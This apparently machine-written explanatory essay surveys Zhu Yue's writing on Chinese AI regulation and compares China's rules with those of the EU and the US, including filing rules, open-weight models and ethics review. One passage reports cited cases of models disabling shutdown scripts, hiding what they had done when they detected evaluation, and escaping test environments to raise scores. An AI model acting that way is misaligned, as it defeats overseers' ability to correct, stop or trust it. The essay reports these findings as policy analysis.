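# Zhu Yue on AI regulation in China, the European Union and the United States

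## Who Zhu Yue is and the Chinese rules he writes about

Zhu Yue (朱悦) is an assistant professor at Tongji University Law School in Shanghai who writes about how China regulates artificial intelligence. He publishes in English as Yue Zhu. China has no general AI law like the one the European Union adopted in 2024. It has many narrower rules, and the ones that affect AI companies most come from a single agency, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). In his two main works, both co-written, Zhu describes these rules, approves of much in them, and takes positions on what should come next.

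Zhu's field is cyber and information law, according to *Yue Zhu*, a short author profile in Internet Policy Review. He is also a research fellow at the Shanghai Collaborative Innovation Center of AI Social Governance, according to the author notes to *Artificial Intelligence “Law(s)” in China*, by Wang, Zhu and colleagues. This preprint is the earlier of his two works, and its authors last consulted their sources in November 2024. Zhu is the corresponding author, though the five authors state that they contributed equally. The other four are a doctoral candidate at the University of Hong Kong, a company data protection officer, a researcher at China's National Information Center and a law lecturer in Guangzhou. All five argue that China should make AI law in steps.

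The later work is a Policy Forum article in the journal *Science*, "China's Emerging Regulation Towards an Open Future for AI", dated 9 October 2025. Zhu is listed first of ten authors in the citation on Tongji University's *Prof. ZHANG Taolue* (2020), the faculty page of a co-author, and Xinhua's *China's emerging AI regulation fosters open, safe AI future* (2025) identifies him as a co-corresponding author. The article credits China's rules with encouraging open-source AI while keeping the risks under control. Two of Zhu's co-authors, Zhang Linghan and Zhou Hui, worked on rival proposals for a Chinese AI law, so an article they both signed is a poor guide to Zhu's own views.

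The only statement from Zhu alone is in the same news report, where Xinhua, the state news agency, paraphrased him as saying that China's framework can offer "a ready-made blueprint" for governing AI globally. No solo essay, interview or WeChat post by him on AI regulation has surfaced in Chinese or English, so almost all the views described below are ones he shares with co-authors.

### Four tiers of rules, and standards underneath

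Foreign observers have predicted that Chinese AI regulation will stay "broad and vague". Wang and colleagues respond by searching each level of the Chinese legal hierarchy for binding rules. They count four tiers.

Laws (法律) rank highest and come from the National People's Congress, the national legislature. None is specifically about AI. Some are general, such as the criminal law, which applies to fraud committed with AI as it does to any other fraud. Others deal with a different subject and contain a clause or two on AI. In late 2024 Wang and colleagues found AI questions in bills and proposals on finance, road traffic, the environment and academic degrees. The degrees bill, for instance, raised the question of whether a student who has AI write a dissertation has breached academic integrity. The legislature put AI on its work plans for 2025 and 2026, but no official draft of a general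 AI law is out, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*.

Next come administrative regulations (行政法规), issued by the State Council, China's cabinet. None of these is specific to AI either, but two overlap with it heavily. One, on network data security, took effect in January 2025 and covers personal data, content safety and algorithmic discrimination by large platforms. The other, in force since January 2024, protects minors online and has an article on algorithms that keep children hooked on their phones.

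Rules specifically about AI first appear at the third tier, which holds the regulations of individual ministries and agencies (部门规章) and of local legislatures (地方性法规). Shanghai and several provinces have enacted AI regulations, but Wang and colleagues conclude that these mostly repeat existing provisions and promote the local industry without adding new legal norms. The agency regulations matter more, and the CAC wrote the three important ones.

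The fourth tier consists of normative documents (规范性文件), which add detail where the higher rules are vague. They cover areas including biometric identification, social credit, financial regulation and self-driving cars.

Technical standards sit outside the four tiers, but Wang and colleagues argue that nobody can understand the system without them. A few standards are mandatory and bind like law. Most are "recommended", but these are less optional in practice than the name suggests, because a company that follows one can gain a presumption that it has complied with the law, or at least favourable evidence in court. When they wrote, by their count, China had proposed one mandatory AI standard and issued many recommended ones.

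### Three regulations from one agency

Each of the CAC's three regulations covers a different use of algorithms. Lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun explain the requirements of the first two in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), an overview of China's AI rules.

The regulation on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022. It applies to the software that picks and orders what people see in news feeds, short-video apps, search results and online shops. Providers may not use customers' habits to charge them unreasonably different prices. They must let users turn off personalised recommendations, explain the basic logic of the recommendations, and provide a mode for minors.

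The regulation on deep synthesis followed in January 2023. Deep synthesis is the Chinese legal term for machine-made text, speech, music, images and virtual people, so it covers deepfakes, AI dubbing and virtual pop idols. The regulation puts duties on the companies that supply the underlying technology as well as on those that run the services.

The third regulation is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since 15 August 2023. The three overlap a good deal, and a chatbot that writes text can fall under all of them. The Interim Measures explicitly take their labelling rules from the deep synthesis regulation and their filing procedure from the regulation on recommendation algorithms.

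The list of rules has grown since the preprint. In September 2024, the CAC's next rules, on labelling AI-generated content, were still only a draft. By July 2026, a further set of interim measures, on AI services that imitate human interaction, had come into force, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's monthly bulletin, *人工智能月刊* (2026). 解 and colleagues think the framework has now basically taken shape.

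### What the Interim Measures require

Article 2 of the Cyberspace Administration of China's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), the Chinese text of the Interim Measures, applies the rules to anyone who uses generative AI to provide the public in mainland China with a service that produces text, images, audio, video or other content. Where the state has separate rules for news publishing, film-making or artistic creation, those take precedence.

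The Interim Measures exclude companies, universities, research institutes and other bodies that develop or use generative AI, as long as they do not offer a generative AI service to the domestic public. The rules therefore do not cover a laboratory that only trains a model, or a bank that gives a chatbot only to its own staff. The article containing this exclusion does not mention open-source release. The view that publishing a model's weights needs no filing depends on interpreting such a release as something other than a service to the public, and that interpretation matters a great deal to the argument in *Science*.

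Article 22 defines a provider as any organisation or individual that offers generative AI services, including through a programming interface, so the rules also cover companies that sell access this way. Under Article 20, if a foreign service breaks the rules while serving users in China, the CAC notifies the relevant bodies to take "technical measures". In *Interim Measures of Generative AI Services Released*, Han Kun's lawyers Duan, Cai and Jin interpret these measures as including blocking the site.

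Article 17 of the Interim Measures applies to providers within their scope whose services have "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity", meaning roughly those that could shape what people think or get them to act together. These providers must carry out a security assessment under the relevant state rules, file their algorithms with the authorities, and update or cancel the filing when things change. The Interim Measures define three terms but not this phrase, so the regulator largely decides which services meet the threshold.

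The April 2023 draft explicitly required all this to happen before launch. The final text drops the word "before", as Jia and Wang (2023) noted in *China's new regulation over Generative AI is less stringent than previously known* on the day the text was released, so Article 17 by itself does not set that deadline. Wang and colleagues nonetheless write that providers must complete registration before they offer services in China. Practice seems to support them, since the CAC calls the number that an approved application has to display a "launch number" (上线编号).

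Providers must also use training data and base models from lawful sources, and they need consent or another legal ground to use personal information. A provider that discovers illegal content has to stop generating it, remove it, retrain the model and report to the authorities. Under Article 19, inspectors can ask where the training data came from, how much there was, how workers labelled it and how the algorithm works, and the provider has to help them.

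### From the April draft to the July text

The CAC published its draft on 11 April 2023 and the final version, a thorough rewrite, on 13 July. Most of the differences below come from the comparison by Duan and colleagues. The wording of the draft's scope clause comes from Han Kun's *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》与征求意见稿对比* (2023), a marked-up version of the two texts, and the change in penalties comes from PwC's *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》正式落地* (2023).

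| Subject | April draft | July text |
|---|---|---|
| Issuing bodies | The CAC alone | The CAC and six other government bodies |
| Scope | Developing or using generative AI products to serve the public | Services to the public only, with an express exclusion for everything else |
| Training data | Ensure that data are true, accurate, objective and diverse | Take effective measures to improve those qualities |
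| Output | Content must be true and accurate | Take effective measures to improve accuracy and reliability |
| Users' identity | Real-name check | No such duty |
| Illegal output | Retrain within three months so that it does not recur | Retrain, with no deadline |
| Security assessment | Any generative AI product for the public | Only services that could sway opinion or mobilise people |
| Penalties | Fines and termination of service | No fines of its own; suspension if a provider refuses to correct itself or the case is serious |

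Nearly every row shows a relaxed requirement. The draft required results that no developer of a language model could have delivered in 2023, such as output that is always true, while the final text requires effort. Duan and colleagues attribute the change to comments from industry and the public, and to a regulator that had come to accept the models' technical limits. They also mention American restrictions on chip exports as background, since Chinese firms already had trouble getting computing power.

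Some of the relaxation is smaller than it looks. Jia and Wang concluded that people could now, technically, use these services anonymously, but Duan and colleagues noted that other Chinese rules on internet services may still require a provider to check who its users are. Under Article 21, the authorities first apply the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and other statutes, which have their own penalties, because the rule itself sits only on the third tier. The lighter penalties of warnings, public criticism and suspension apply only where those statutes don't cover the violation.

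The political content rules did not soften in the same way. Providers must uphold "core socialist values", and Article 4 forbids content that incites subversion of the state, damages the national image or undermines national unity. A provider whose chatbot gets a date wrong has to show that it took "effective measures" to be accurate, but that wording does not apply if the chatbot calls for the overthrow of the socialist system. Jia and Wang saw the whole revision as an attempt to get the benefits of ChatGPT-like services while preserving political security.

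Zhu has made no known comment on any of these changes, but he and his co-authors single out registration in the CAC's approach.

### The algorithm registry

Wang and colleagues call the algorithm registry the centre of the CAC's approach. Providers of certain recommendation, deep synthesis and generative AI services must file details of those services in the registry, much of which is public.

They write that by August 2024 "over 2579 deep synthesis algorithms and generative AIs" were on the registry, but that figure includes hundreds of entries that are neither. The source in their footnote lists 1,919 deep synthesis algorithms, 446 information service algorithms, 188 generative AI entries and 26 local ones, which add up to exactly 2,579. Deep synthesis and generative AI alone account for 2,107.

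Two filing procedures are also easy to confuse. The law firm Haldanes describes a general filing for certain kinds of algorithm and a separate one for generative AI models. Recent official counts cover only the generative AI filings, so they are comparable with the figure of 188, not 2,579.

By 31 October 2026, providers had completed filings for 1,245 generative AI services, more than six times the August 2024 figure, according to a 20 November notice from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Applications that only call a model already filed by someone else follow a lighter procedure and register with the local branch of the CAC. There were 955 of these. Under both procedures, applications already online must show users which model they run on and the corresponding filing or registration number.

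Growth is speeding up. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports totals of 748 filings and 435 registrations at the end of 2025. The first ten months of 2026 therefore added 497 filings, compared with 446 in all of 2025, and 520 registrations, compared with 330. The 133 services that completed filing in September and October included three that run on mobile phones and one that imitates human interaction. The notice gives no figures for recommendation or deep synthesis algorithms, so it doesn't show how much the old total of 2,579 has changed.

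The registry does not cover the whole Chinese AI market. In July 2026 Merits & Tree reported that in the first phase of a CAC clean-up campaign, the authorities had acted against more than 14,000 AI products for breaking the rules. Three months later, the two generative AI lists together held about 2,200 entries. Many of the 14,000 products may never have needed to file, and the campaign may count products differently, but with that many offenders, the market is clearly much larger than the lists.

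## Open models and extreme risks

In the October 2025 *Science* article, Zhu and his nine co-authors argue that China's rules help developers share AI models openly, and that openness will eventually make the most dangerous AI easier to govern. They mostly discuss open-weight models, whose trained parameters (the weights) anyone can download and run. Chinese sources usually call these open-source. The description of the argument below is based on a short summary from the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), which publishes the journal, and a short news report from Xinhua.

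Xinhua, the state news agency, reports that the authors found the Chinese system "notably effective" at encouraging open-source innovation while keeping safety risks under control. The AAAS summary also reports a need for clarity, harmonization and simplification. Xinhua leaves this out, which makes the authors seem more satisfied with the system than they were.

### The six pillars

The paper describes Chinese AI regulation as resting on six pillars, the first of which is the open-source exemption. A company can put a model on GitHub or Hugging Face, two big sites for sharing code and models, without filing anything with the regulator. The exemption relies on the view that uploading a model isn't providing a service to the public. Someone who later builds a public chatbot on the model may well have to file, but a person who downloads the weights and runs them privately does not.

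The research exemption works the same way: a university team need not file for a chatbot that it keeps for academic use.

The third pillar is the Internet Courts, specialised courts that hear disputes over new technology and that the authors think make the law more efficient. *The Promise and Perils of China’s Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 article by Angela Zhang, a law professor then at the University of Hong Kong, gives a good example. In November 2023 the Beijing Internet Court ruled that an image made with Stable Diffusion, an image generator, could be copyrighted because a person had chosen the prompts and settings. The court treated the software as a tool, like a camera. American authorities have typically refused copyright for such images. The ruling has little to do with extreme risks, but it gave the industry an early answer, though Zhang thinks it could backfire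 by flooding the courts with disputes and discouraging human artists.

Two pillars tighten the rules. One is stricter governance of AI in research to protect research integrity, presumably against problems such as AI-written dissertations, which came up in the debate over the degrees bill. The other is compulsory ethics review for some high-risk AI work. The government issued detailed rules for these reviews in 2026.

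The sixth and last pillar is staged release. A company first tests its product in a closed environment, then moves it step by step into real use. The paper's example is driverless cars, which go through road testing before a full market launch. If a car behaves badly at any stage, the company can take it off the road. The developer of an open-weight model can test it privately for as long as it likes, but uploading the weights is a single, irreversible step, so staged release does little for the models covered by the first pillar.

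Of the two parts of "notably effective", the claim about innovation is easier to support. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) report in *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford policy brief, that Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of downloads on Hugging Face between August 2024 and August 2025, and American developers for 15.8%. In September 2025, 63% of the new modified models on the site were based on Chinese models. It is less clear how much the filing exemption contributed. Meinhardt and colleagues think government support played a substantial role, but they also point to labs' desire for credibility and customers, and note that DeepSeek seems to have succeeded with little or no direct state help.

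### From openness to enforcement

The authors, as quoted by Xinhua, argue for openness on safety grounds. They say frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems, is progressing so rapidly that national institutions and international governance must urgently enforce standards against recklessness and misuse. This requires "in-depth global cooperation", which they say has always needed openness and always will. They therefore want an open future for AI. This argument is the closest thing on record to a view from Zhu on extreme risks.

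The starting point looks sound. The *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from China's cybersecurity standards committee (TC260), collects some alarming reports. Some models have disabled the scripts meant to shut them down. Others have detected that they were being evaluated and hidden what they had done, or broken out of a test environment into real outside systems to get a better score.

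Enforcement depends partly on international cooperation. Anyone anywhere can download weights uploaded in one country, so a government that restrains only its own labs is still exposed to weights released by labs elsewhere. But the authors go too far when they call cooperation a prerequisite for *national* institutions too. The Chinese government needs no foreign partner to stop Chinese companies from releasing weights. It can certainly do so by law or by other means, as Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*.

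The argument is weakest where it moves from cooperation to openness, because "openness" can mean publishing weights or, more loosely, scientists and governments talking to each other. Webster traces the official phrase "open source and openness" to a 2017 development plan, written before today's language models existed, when it meant sharing technology in general. TC260's principle of open cooperation is about cross-border exchanges and aligning rules and standards, partly through the World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries founded in July 2026. Governments could do all of this while every lab kept its weights private, just as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on limits to nuclear weapons without publishing the designs.

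A better argument for open weights is that they make inspection easier. Outsiders can test a downloaded model without the developer's permission, but they struggle to audit the opaque safety rules of closed models, as TC260 complains. Countries can enforce a shared standard more easily if they can examine each other's models, so open weights are useful for cooperation. The authors claim that openness is necessary, but a developer could also give inspectors private access.

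### Weights that nobody can recall

The most serious objection is that international standards could take many years, while developers are releasing model weights now. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) explains that nobody can recall weights once they are published, and that after other people have modified and shared them, neither the developer nor the regulator can see where they went. The paper also reports that Gu Lingyun, an AI researcher in Beijing, raised the same concern in May 2026 at a roundtable held by the Supreme People's Court's intellectual property court.

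TC260 adds that users of an open model may remove, weaken or bypass its safeguards, and that the developer cannot repair every copy. A company that runs a closed model on its own servers can ban a user, fix a flaw quickly or withdraw the model. The argument in *Science* is about how the world reaches enforceable standards. It doesn't address a dangerous model released before those standards exist, which would remain in circulation afterwards.

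The exemption from filing removes a check before release, but that check would probably do little about extreme risks. Zhang found that the security assessments under the Interim Measures focus mostly on controlling information and neglect other parts of AI safety. A model could presumably pass by avoiding forbidden political content and still help its user write malware. Ending the exemption would therefore subject every upload to a political check. To reduce extreme risks, a check would have to test for dangerous abilities.

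### Angela Zhang's case against lenient rules

Zhang criticizes China's approach to AI regulation in general and doesn't single out open models. She argues that the Chinese state has little commitment to strict rules because it invests in AI, supplies data for it and buys it, as well as regulating it. In her view, the state uses its AI regulations mainly to show the industry that it has government support. That helps Chinese companies in the short term, while dangers build up in areas the regulator isn't monitoring.

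She gives several reasons to expect this. The Interim Measures leave out research, companies' internal use and AI sold to other businesses. By January 2024, only about 40 of China's 238 large language models had approval. She takes the total from Baidu's founder, Robin Li. Fierce competition was leading companies to give safety a lower priority, and some leading models had not gone through rigorous tests for dangerous capabilities.

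Zhang sees the same pattern in Covid-19, the 2021 energy crisis and the property crackdown, where the government acted forcefully but only after the problem had become very hard or costly to reverse. Open weights are a particularly poor fit for this style of government, because a crackdown after a disaster could stop further releases but could not undo those already made.

Some of her evidence is out of date. The models that worried her were roughly as capable as GPT-3.5, which could hardly have caused a catastrophe. By August 2026, according to Webster, the consensus in Silicon Valley was that China's leading open models were about six months behind the leading American ones. If testing and review have not kept pace, her argument is stronger now than when she made it.

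Zhu has published no known reply to Zhang but, going by the *Science* article, could answer that Chinese rules are lenient about some things and increasingly strict about others, including research, and that staged release lets regulators learn before a product spreads. Zhu could also point out that Zhang herself ends up urging international cooperation and wants Washington to rethink its chip export controls to further it.

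But Zhang agrees with Zhu and his co-authors less than it seems. Zhang wants the United States and China to work together *to prevent the proliferation of advanced AI systems*. Publishing the weights of an advanced system is proliferation, so on Zhang's view cooperation would at some point have to limit openness. Zhu and his co-authors think openness makes cooperation possible.

### Ethics review since April 2026

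The suggested reply became somewhat stronger six months after the *Science* article. On 3 April 2026 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other agencies issued measures on ethics review for AI, which took effect the same day. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* includes a full unofficial translation. The measures cover work in the laboratory, where Zhang had found a gap, because they apply to research and development that may pose ethical risks to, among other things, human dignity, public order, health or the environment.

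Universities, research institutes and companies that do such work must set up an ethics committee. If they have no suitable committee, they must use an outside service centre. The project leader submits a plan covering the project's data sources and algorithms, a risk assessment and an emergency plan. Under the general procedure, at least five committee members meet, and they normally have 30 days to approve the project, demand changes or reject it. They consider, among other things, whether users can control the system and intervene in it. They generally check on approved projects at least once a year, and can suspend or end them.

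Some work also needs a second review by experts whom the authorities appoint. The list currently covers the development of:

- human–machine systems that strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health
- models and applications that can influence public opinion or mobilise people
- highly autonomous decision systems where safety or health is at stake.

Models that could help someone design a pathogen or break into a power grid are not specifically listed, but the ministries can add to the list.

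Article 26 lets developers skip the second review if they already go through a filing or registration that covers ethics. A developer that only uploads weights never files, so it seems unable to use this waiver. Read literally, then, the measures require expert review for developing an open model that could sway public opinion, even though uploading that model requires no filing. If the authorities apply the text this way, the open-source exemption leaves at least one outside check in place, and the authors' position is stronger than the objection about filing suggests.

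However, the measures contain no rule on releasing model weights. Zhang also complained in 2024 that ethics review relied heavily on self-regulation, and for most projects the developer's own committee still decides.

### The AI Safety Governance Framework

TC260 works under the CAC, and its framework is non-binding guidance. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States does, so the framework is a fair indication of official thinking.

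Version 2.0 came out in September 2025. Sheehan and Singer call it the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open weights. TC260 warned that a flaw in an open model could spread to everything people build on it, and that criminals would find it easier to train "malicious models". It also raised the risk of terrorists learning about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Its remedy for the open-model risks was a single line about strengthening the assessment of how flaws spread, which Sheehan and Singer found unsatisfying. A month later, in the *Science* article, Zhu and his co-authors credited the system with keeping risks under control, although the regulator's own standards body had described some that it barely knew how to address.

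The committee drafted version 3.0 under the CAC's guidance, with help from research bodies and companies, and released it on 14 September 2026, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster still lists it as non-mandatory. TC260 notes that open models' safeguards can be removed and their copies can't be fixed, but it also describes the faults of closed models and doesn't present either kind as the safe choice. It warns that a person can now carry out a complex cyberattack by giving instructions in ordinary language. It also calls for work on shared international norms for catastrophic AI risks, which is close to what the *Science* paper proposes.

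A remark made around the framework's release is harder to reconcile with the *Science* paper's claim, which was made a year earlier. In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC's data and technology centre, which helped to draft the framework, discussed gaps in current compliance work. Wang said China urgently needed to establish regular professional testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails. This applies to closed models as well, but without routine tests of the guardrails, nobody can be confident that the system controls risk effectively.

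### Attackers with open models

Some of the harm is already happening. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were combining software meant for testing a client's defences with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers provide illicit access to models that run on a company's servers. The agency found that AI was making attacks faster, larger, more persistent and cheaper.

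This partly supports the objection to open weights, but criminals also use illegal resellers to get models whose owners never published them. The agency added that the attackers exploited no new weaknesses and that the tools gave them no capability that a typical attacker lacked before. Martin's account is therefore good evidence that ordinary crime is getting cheaper, but weak evidence about catastrophes. Martin does not report which countries the open models came from.

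Webster cites an analysis in which the American and British governments rated the cyberattack abilities of recent top Chinese models well below those of the best American ones. They also found that the safeguards of Kimi K3, whose weights the startup Moonshot AI published in July 2026, did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive operations. The newsletter AI Safety in China reports that a major Chinese state-affiliated think tank also evaluated coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks.

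In defense of open release, an engineer at the Chinese company Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that publishing the weights of the biggest models changes little, because most people lack the computing power to run them at a threatening scale, and the United States, which has it, already has stronger models. This argument is reasonable for the very largest models, which Webster thinks can need millions of dollars of hardware to run at full capacity, but it doesn't apply to the cheap models that the British agency described.

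The other reply, from Chinese experts who spoke to Webster, is that if advanced AI proves dangerous in an unexpected way, the Americans will probably find out first, and Beijing will have time to block the next Chinese release. This works only while China stays behind. It also assumes that the warning comes before the dangerous model is released, since open weights can't be recalled afterward.

### Releasing some weights and withholding others

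Many people in this debate want something between publishing everything and publishing nothing. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues for tiers, in which a model's openness depends on its demonstrated safety and the risks of its use. Chinese scholars have similar ideas. Chen Bing of Nankai University has proposed a simple filing for basic open-source technology, and security assessments and export controls for frontier technology. Core technology that bears on national security would, in principle, not be openly released. Huang Li would ban publishing the weights of any model that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or find vulnerabilities in computer systems.

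Cheung and Wang also count Zhu's co-authors Zhou Hui and Zhang Linghan among the experts who have argued for tiered regulation, so at least two of the people who wrote the *Science* article support both openness and different rules for different models. Zhu's own view on tiers is not on record. The argument from cooperation is compatible with tiers, provided that "openness" doesn't require publishing every model's weights.

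The Chinese government has begun to consider limits of its own. By July 2026 the Ministry of Commerce had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss restricting the most advanced models, but when Cheung and Wang wrote in August, no legislation included a tiered system.

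## How China's rules compare with those of the EU and the US

Zhu translated the January 2024 text of the EU AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, into Chinese. *欧盟《人工智能法》(Artificial Intelligence Act)*, a reading list made by a user named Helen, also lists Zhu's translation of the version that the European Parliament passed that March. The translation of the January text runs to 126 pages and opens with a short note, which is the only known comment on AI law from Zhu alone apart from the Xinhua paraphrase. In it, Zhu calls the Act extraordinarily important for AI and the digital economy worldwide and promises an article-by-article study, which has not been found. Zhu praises the law's importance rather than its contents, so the note does not show whether Zhu thinks China should copy it. No writing by Zhu on American AI policy or executive orders has been found.

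In the preprint, Wang, Zhu and colleagues say that China resembles the EU in its definition of AI, the AI clauses in its other laws and its technical standards.

### A borrowed definition and scattered clauses

The authors define AI as an automated system with some autonomy that serves specific or general purposes and can influence its physical or virtual surroundings through predictions, recommendations or decisions. They say this definition closely mirrors Article 3(1) of the Act.

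This definition leaves out two parts of the one in the EU's AI Act. Under the Act, an AI system must *infer* from its input how to produce its output, and the outputs include "content". Philipp Hacker, a German law professor, explained at the Philip K. H. Wong Centre for Chinese Law's online event *Will the EU's AI Act Have a 'Brussels Effect' on China?* (2024) that inference separates AI from ordinary software, such as a spreadsheet that adds up a column. Without this requirement, a thermostat would arguably count as AI. The omission of "content" is odder, since generative AI produces content and the CAC has a regulation specifically on generative AI. In any case, this is a working definition and not one from a Chinese statute, so it isn't evidence that Chinese law resembles EU law.

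The paper also compares the AI clauses scattered through Chinese bills with Annex III of the EU AI Act, which lists the areas in which AI can count as high-risk, including employment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. The comparison is fair as far as breadth goes, because both cover many parts of life.

China's rules differ from the EU's AI Act in their details. The Act's education entry covers AI that schools use to admit or assess students, while the Chinese degrees bill dealt with cheating by students. High-risk uses under the Act also share one set of duties, which the research office of the Hong Kong Legislative Council (2025) summarises as technical documentation, record-keeping, human oversight and data governance. China's clauses have no shared set of duties, so a rule on self-driving cars does not help someone rejected by a bank's algorithm.

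### Two systems of technical standards

The comparison of standards is the most developed of the three. The EU relies on harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. If a company follows one, the AI Act presumes that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Wang and colleagues argue that Chinese standards work similarly. That is roughly right, but the Act guarantees this presumption, while a company that follows a recommended Chinese standard may or may not receive it.

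In October 2024 they searched China's national standards platform for "人工智能" (artificial intelligence) and found 11 national, 11 industry and 13 local standards, with 36 more in preparation. These figures are now out of date, since China planned to have more than 50 domestic AI standards by 2026. The counts were probably too low even in 2024, because a search for that phrase would tend to miss AI standards with other names, such as the 2021 national standard on levels of driving automation, which they discuss later in the paper.

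They compare China's 2024 guidelines on AI industry standards with *AI Watch*, a 2023 report from the EU's Joint Research Centre, and conclude that the similarities "significantly outweigh the differences". Both sides draw on international cooperation, fit their standards to their own laws and combine domestic standards with international ones. Both are strict about training data. Both also follow a sequence that the authors call "Discover-Resolve-Verify": agree on terms and basic concepts, write standards for particular technologies and industries, then examine how these work in practice and fill the gaps.

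Most of this would be true of any country that takes part in international standard-setting. The two documents are also different in kind, since one is a government plan for building an industry and the other is a research survey written before the Act was adopted. A more interesting difference is that China's plan, according to the preprint, extends to chips, sensors and the use of AI in manufacturing, while EU harmonised standards have the narrower purpose of helping companies show that they comply with the law.

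The authors attribute the differences to industry. China's digital economy was worth 53.9 trillion yuan in 2023, or 42.8% of GDP, and China has "super apps" like WeChat and a strong electric-car industry, while the EU has no platforms of that size. They claim that China's digital infrastructure far outpaces the EU's but give no EU figure for comparison. According to the Hong Kong Legislative Council, venture capitalists invested $7.9 billion in AI in the EU in 2023, $18.3 billion in mainland China and $54.8 billion in the United States. Industry could plausibly explain why China would write more standards for cars and factories, but not why a Chinese chatbot has to pass a test on socialist values.

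### Similar standards, different laws

Similar standards are weak evidence of similar regulation. A standard can describe how to test a model, but the law determines who must run the test, what counts as failing and whether the government sees the result before launch.

Hacker pointed out at the Philip K. H. Wong Centre for Chinese Law event that the EU's AI Act requires security measures, adversarial testing and incident reports for the most powerful models, but not content moderation. He contrasted this with China's focus on whether a model's output fits the values and customs of society. He thought the EU should have required some moderation too, to reduce hate speech and fake news. He also explained that under the Act, companies whose AI was previously unregulated can mostly audit themselves and generally don't need a regulator's approval. A Chinese and a European company could follow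 the same testing standard, but the Chinese company would check its model for banned political content and the European company would check whether its model helps with cyberattacks.

The laws also have similarities. Shen Weixing, a law professor at Tsinghua University, noted at the same event that both China and the EU exempt AI that is used purely for research or has not reached the market. Angela Zhang found more similarities than differences between the EU and the United States, because EU negotiators had toned down the duties for general-purpose models until they came close to President Biden's executive order on AI. President Trump revoked that order nine months later, which could be done quickly because it wasn't a statute.

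### Parent, night watchman and partner

Ling Bin and Ma Runyi (2025), two scholars at Peking University Law School, instead compare how governments treat companies. Their paper, *家长式防控、守夜人看护与伴侣型监管*, describes three models of AI governance. They liken the EU to a protective parent, with strict rules meant to prevent harm even if they put off investors. They describe the United States as a night watchman that relies on existing laws and agencies and mostly steps in after something has gone wrong. They see China and Britain as partners to their AI companies, which the two governments fund and guide but also watch closely. They borrow the idea of partnership from companionate marriage and companion animals, and stress that the partners are not equals.

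The scheme includes things that a comparison of standards misses, such as public funding and the structure of the agencies. Neither China nor Britain has a general AI law or a new regulator just for AI. In each country, an existing agency leads and covers what other regulators don't (the CAC in China, the Information Commissioner's Office in Britain), while medical and financial regulators still oversee their own sectors. Zhang expected weak safety rules because the Chinese state both backs and regulates AI, whereas Ling and Ma see a working partnership.

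Grouping China with Britain under "partnership" is the weak point of the comparison. The authors themselves say that China's rules amount to a system of prior permission for high-risk AI and that its mandatory security assessments resemble EU-style prevention. Britain has rejected broad, rigid AI legislation and relies mostly on existing regulators. A company must file a public chatbot with the government in China but not in Britain, yet the label covers both countries. The authors say they don't mean to rank the models, but they also write that countries with AI ambitions tend to prefer partnership, which comes close to recommending it.

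The "night watchman" label for the US also fits less well than it did. In 2025 Ling and Ma judged that Trump had changed very little in practice. That December, Trump signed an order intended to limit state regulation of AI. Olivier Sylvain, a law professor interviewed in Hendrix's *A Critical Look at Trump's AI Executive Order* (2025), expected it to fail in court. WHQR's *Trump signs order requesting AI companies submit products for government review* (2026) reports that, under a further order, the government asks companies to submit new models for review up to 30 days before release. This goes beyond a night watchman's usual role, but it is only a request, and Congress has passed no general AI law.

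Market structure may explain more than any of the three labels. Jernite, Chen and colleagues report in *China's AI Policies* that 15 organisations in China and four in the United States have published an original model with at least 250 billion parameters on Hugging Face since the start of 2025. They argue that Washington can influence AI through contracts with a few dominant companies, while Beijing has many competing developers and relies more on rules set in advance. This supports the preprint's focus on industry as an explanation and extends it to the United States.

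### An example: open weights, then a chatbot

The following example is hypothetical and does not come from Zhu. In December 2026, an AI company with annual revenue above $500 million posts the weights of a new model for anyone to download. It then uses the model to launch a public chatbot in China, the EU and the United States.

The amount of computation used in training matters in some of these places. A common estimate is six arithmetic operations for each parameter and each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. If the model has 100 billion parameters and the company trained it on 20 trillion tokens, the total is

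6 × 10¹¹ × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, or FLOP.

In China, a company that uploads a model's weights doesn't have to file anything with the CAC, whatever the model's size, because of the open-source exemption. The ethics measures of April 2026 may still require an expert review of the development work.

The EU AI Act applies even to models that are free to download. Providers of general-purpose models, meaning models that can do a wide range of tasks, must normally keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Article 53 waives the first two requirements for models released under a free and open-source licence, provided that the weights and basic information about the model are public.

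This exemption is easy to get wrong. Meta's Llama 3 didn't count as open-source because its licence restricted use by very large companies. But Carme Artigas, who led the negotiations on the Act, told the Philip K. H. Wong Centre for Chinese Law event that the reason was Meta's failure to disclose the weights, which Meta had just published.

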